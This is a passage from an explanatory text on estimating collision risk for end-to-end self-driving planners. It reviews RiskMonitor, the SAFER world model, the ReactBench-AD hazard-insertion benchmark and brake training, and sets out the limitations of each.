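Most of the methods described so far need a list of road users with predicted paths and probabilities, which a driving system trained end to end may not produce. In such a system, a single network turns camera images into a path for the car, and any information about car B is spread over thousands of internal numbers. Some of these networks still output predicted paths for other road users. Others output only the plan, sometimes with a sentence explaining it. For those, engineers also have to train the risk estimate from examples of danger, which are rare in real driving.

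### Learning from plans that come too close

RiskMonitor, which could partly detect collisions with objects that perception had missed, is a small network attached to a finished planner. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* tests it on four planners without changing them. Just before outputting its paths, each planner has a "token", a list of a few hundred numbers, for each road user and one for its own plan. One version of RiskMonitor takes only these tokens. The other also takes the car's planned position relative to each road user's predicted position at six moments over the next 3 s. This version scores each road user separately and adds the highest score to the overall score, because hitting just one road user is enough to make a plan unsafe.

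To get enough examples, the researchers compare where each plan would have taken the car with where the other road users actually went. They count a plan as a collision if it would have brought the car within 1 m of another road user. Depending on the planner, 7.4 to 8.1% of plans do.

Few of these would have been crashes. In the standard test for VAD, one of the four planners, 0.35% of plans overlap another road user at the three-second mark. In the running example, the ego vehicle passes B with 1.6 m to spare, so if B drifted just over 0.6 m towards it, that would count as a collision. The score is closer to the chance of a tight pass than to a collision probability, and it ignores severity.

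The researchers compared RiskMonitor with two explicit methods that use the planner's own predictions. The first checks whether the plan comes within 1 m of anyone's most likely path. The second calculates a collision probability from all the predicted paths. The table shows how often, on the nuScenes recordings, each method rates a randomly chosen plan that comes too close as riskier than one that doesn't. Guessing would give 50%.

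| Method | UniAD | VAD | GenAD | SparseDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision probability from predicted paths | 76% | 71% | 73% | 76% |
| Distance check on the most likely paths | 79% | 72% | 77% | 78% |
| RiskMonitor, tokens only | 82% | 85% | 87% | 88% |
| RiskMonitor, tokens and geometry | 90% | 91% | 90% | 91% |

The distance check is usually right when it reports a conflict, but it finds only 45 to 61% of the plans that come too close. It gives the rest a score of zero because the planner predicted the wrong path or missed the object. The tokens help rank these cases.

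The tokens don't replace the geometry, however. On average precision, a measure that penalises false alarms more when real collisions are rare, the version with tokens only was not significantly better than the distance check for any planner. A significant improvement required adding the relative positions, which for UniAD accounted for about two thirds of the gain over the tokens alone.

Even the better version raises many false alarms. It detected 34 to 54% of the episodes in which a plan came too close when allowed one false alarm every two minutes, and 71 to 84% when allowed one every 30 seconds. The test recordings last only 50 minutes, which is too short to measure how the monitor would perform at one false alarm per hour. The researchers say they do not claim that it is ready for the road.

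### Braking when the monitor raises an alarm

They also let the alarms brake a simulated car driven by UniAD. The simulator, NeuroNCAP, generates camera images from real recordings and adds a road user on a collision course. These are the shares of runs that ended in a collision:

| Scenario | UniAD alone | Braking on the distance check | Braking on tokens only | Braking on tokens and geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
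| Stationary road user ahead | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Fast approach from the front | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Approach from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The second row is the best evidence that tokens contain cues missing from the predicted paths. The distance check hardly helps there, and the monitor without geometry does best. But that monitor also had a higher false-alarm rate in four of the five sets of scenes used to choose its alarm threshold, so some of its advantage may come from braking more readily.

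The test does not penalise needless braking, because every scenario is dangerous and the car, once it starts braking, continues until the run ends. The comparison lacks a car that brakes in every run, which would show how much of the improvement depends on recognising danger. The researchers present the braking rule as a proof of concept and suggest calibrating the score and braking more gently when the score is less certain.

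### Staging crashes for a world model

In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) address the shortage of crash data by causing crashes in the CARLA simulator. They let half-trained driving programs make mistakes, and sometimes overrode a competent program, for example by keeping the throttle open when it would have braked. About 600 hours of this driving produced 30,566 collisions. They also used the competent program to label every moment with the action it would have taken.

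From these data they trained a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will unfold if the car carries out a given series of commands. The model doesn't use camera images. It receives the simulator's exact map of the road and everyone on it, within a square 38 m wide, so perception can't fail. Ten times a second, the planner tries out 270 series of commands, each 1.6 s long. For each of the 16 steps in a series, a risk output estimates the probability that a collision has happened by then. The planner prefers commands with a high value of

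score = predicted return − 50 × (average of the 16 probabilities)

where the return rewards good driving, such as keeping to the route at a suitable speed. An early collision raises more of the 16 probabilities than a late one. A certain collision half a second away costs 37.5 points, while one at the end of the horizon costs only 3.1.

The 270 paths, drawn on the map, cover part of the area that the car could reach in 1.6 s, and the risk output marks the dangerous places within it. In an example from a second simulator, similar to the running example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 14.4 m/s and a car in the lane to its right, travelling at 8.5 m/s, is about to cut in. Every path the planner tried had a risk penalty, from 19.7 to 39.2 points, which here also covers leaving the road. The planner chose a blend of the best paths, with a penalty of 19.4, that keeps as far left as possible within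 the lane.

One decision takes 22 ms on a single graphics card, much less than one evaluation of the escape-route score.

Drivers in the training data brake hard when they are in danger, so a network can also learn that braking causes collisions. To prevent this, Qu and colleagues penalise the network whenever its risk estimate for a plan rises after they add braking. This rule suits car B, but stopping can also lead to a crash, as it did when the Cruise car was hit in San Francisco. In the second simulator, other cars follow recorded paths and can run into a car that slows down, so the researchers switched the rule off there while the planner was learning from its own driving.

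### Early warnings, except before its own crashes

Qu and colleagues tested how early the risk output detects a collision by replaying 450 crashes from the staged driving (150 each with vehicles, pedestrians and other objects) and 150 control segments without a crash. They gave the model the commands the driver went on to use, so it had to predict only their outcome.

The median predicted probability of a crash stayed near zero until about 2.2 s before impact, then rose steeply. From one second before impact, the predicted probability was above 0.5 in at least 95% of the crashes, and it never exceeded 0.29 in the controls. The output was less accurate about when crashes would happen. At 1.6 s before impact, its predictions implied that only 56% of the crashes would have happened by the time step at which they actually occurred.

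For car B, 2.2 s would be early enough, because the ego vehicle has to start braking only 0.6 s before the cars would touch.

The test is easier than it looks because the crashes come from the model's training data. The controls total only seven and a half minutes of driving, too little to measure a realistic false-alarm rate.

The output also isn't a calibrated probability. In training, each collision counted 20 times as much as it otherwise would, to make up for the rarity of collisions. If the true probability is p, the output that minimises this weighted error is

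q = 20p / (20p + 1 − p)

An output of 0.5 then corresponds to a true probability of 1 in 21, or about 5%. In 228 closed-loop drives, where the planner controls the car, the final system had 68 collisions while moving. During the last 1.6 s before impact, the risk output for the chosen plan exceeded 0.5 in only 4% of the collisions with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians. The median stayed below 0.02 until impact. These results are more worrying because weighting the collisions should have made the output too high.

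The planner's choices explain part of this. It avoids plans that the risk output marks as dangerous, so most of the remaining crashes are ones the output did not predict. Suppose ten plans each have a true risk of 10%, and the network independently estimates each plan's risk as either 5% or 15%, with equal probability. At least one estimate will almost certainly be 5%, and the planner will choose a plan with that estimate. The reported risk is then half the true risk, even though the network's errors average zero. Qu and colleagues prove a general version of this effect for the planner's overall score.

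The output still contained some information. Two seconds before impact, it was higher for a collision than for a control segment 89% of the time. An alarm set at 0.04 would not have sounded in any control segment, but at any given moment it would also have missed more than half of the coming collisions.

Adding a penalty based on the risk output to the planner cut collisions with pedestrians from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 km, and those with vehicles from 31.7 to 28.3. After the planner had learned from its own driving and the researchers had added more staged encounters with pedestrians, the rates were 5.5 for pedestrians and 16.0 for vehicles, which is still a collision with a vehicle about every 6 km.

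This improvement may not require a separate risk output. DreamerV3, a general-purpose learning method trained on the same data, collided with pedestrians 1.1 times and with vehicles 17.1 times per 100 km. Its overall driving score did not differ significantly from SAFER's. The staged failures may therefore matter more than how the system represents risk.

### Hazards inserted into real scenes

A planner with no explicit risk estimate can still be safe if it responds to danger. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six recent driving models. Four are vision-language-action models, which extend a network trained on images and text to output a path. The other two, DriveWAM and SimWAM, build on networks that generate video.

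The researchers took 4,273 real scenes and inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car where the ego vehicle would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 s later. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any change in the plan must come from the object. Each model planned once with the object visible and once without it, and the researchers checked whether each plan was safe with the object there. The table shows how many percentage points the share of safe plans rose when the model could see an object placed 2 s ahead. Each model was tested on scenes similar to its training data.

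| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Even in the best case, which was Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian, 62% of the plans were unsafe. Some models hardly changed their plans. Across all four notice times, 35% of AutoVLA's paths moved by less than 5 cm on average when a pedestrian stepped in front of the car.

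With half a second's notice, no model gained more than 0.7 points. Braking could not have prevented some of those crashes, which made up 22% of the samples in one of the two datasets and 28% in the other. A car travelling at a steady speed of v m/s has 0.5v metres left when it gets half a second's notice. Stopping at 8 m/s² takes v²/16 metres, so the car can stop in time only if it is travelling below 8 m/s (29 km/h), and the scenes include speeds up to 40 km/h.

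Unavoidable crashes don't explain the models' small gains, because at least 72% of the crashes could have been avoided and excluding the rest changed the gains by at most 0.2 points. These percentages assume that the car brakes immediately. With a delay of 0.2 s, the limit falls to 17 km/h and more crashes become unavoidable. With a full second's notice, braking could prevent every crash in the benchmark, but the largest gain was still only 13 points.

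An ordinary object detector found 99.3% of the objects, which Theodoridis and colleagues cite as evidence against the objection that the models ignored them because they looked artificial. They also tested three of the models on 308 unedited images with a real stationary vehicle ahead, changing only the speed given to the model as its own. With one second's notice or less, none of the plans was safe.

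A second limitation, which is harder to answer, is that the benchmark examines one plan per scene, while a real car replans several times a second. A model that starts braking half a second late would fail the test but might still avoid the crash if it has two seconds to react.

### Teaching a planner to brake

The reactions are probably weak because emergencies are rare in the training data. Over ReCogDrive's three stages of training, its score for ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but at speeds below 20 km/h its gain from seeing a stationary car fell from 10.4 to 3.3 points.

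Theodoridis and colleagues then briefly trained an earlier version of ReCogDrive on scenes edited to place an object in the car's path. For the correct response, they kept the recorded path but had the car brake hard enough to stop 1 m before the object, or at 8 m/s² if that was impossible. They also included scenes with the same objects beside the path, to keep the model from learning to brake for anything that looked inserted.

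The average gain rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, while the score for ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. The model also braked for animals, which were absent from this training, with a gain of 28.1 points. In the unedited images, the share of safe plans rose from 7% to 54%. Training examples can therefore come from sources other than real crashes. However, all of these examples involve an object already in the car's path, so they wouldn't teach a model to slow down for car B before it cuts in.

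### Looking for the reason behind a score

With explicit prediction, an engineer can check each part of a risk estimate separately. If the risk from car B is 0.2, the parts are the predicted chance of a cut-in and the calculation showing that the cars would then touch. Waymo could trace the Phoenix crashes to the mismatch between the pickup and the tow truck.

RiskMonitor's version with geometry preserves some of this, because its separate scores can show which road user looks most dangerous. The part of the score that comes from the tokens can't be broken down this way. Qu and colleagues trained an extra output to describe the scenes that their world model predicts. Its descriptions of the scene 1.6 s ahead were right in 77% of cases when a traffic light was about to change, and in 49% when vehicles were about to appear ahead or leave. But the planner never uses these descriptions, so they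 can't show why it chose a path.

The Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they plan. When Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a pedestrian, the text usually mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing or stopping, but in most cases the plan didn't slow the car enough. Even when the researchers replaced the text with an instruction to stop immediately, Alpamayo 1.5 collided in more than half of the samples with two seconds' notice.

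Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found the same gap in Alpamayo 1.5 and located it between recognising the hazard and generating the path. When they added the missing constraint while the model generated its plan, intrusion into the hazard's footprint fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. They changed nothing else in the model, so it could already produce a safe path. This is encouraging for monitors that use a planner's internal numbers, because a hazard may be detectable in those numbers even when the plan doesn't avoid it.

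It also means that engineers can't rely on the written reason to explain the plan. A more reliable check is to add or remove an object and see whether the plan changes, as ReactBench-AD does. The escape-route score makes a similar comparison, with and without each actor. It can do this while the car is driving because it has a list of actors and can remove them one at a time. To make this comparison for a pedestrian, a planner that works directly from camera images would first need a realistic image of the same street without that pedestrian.
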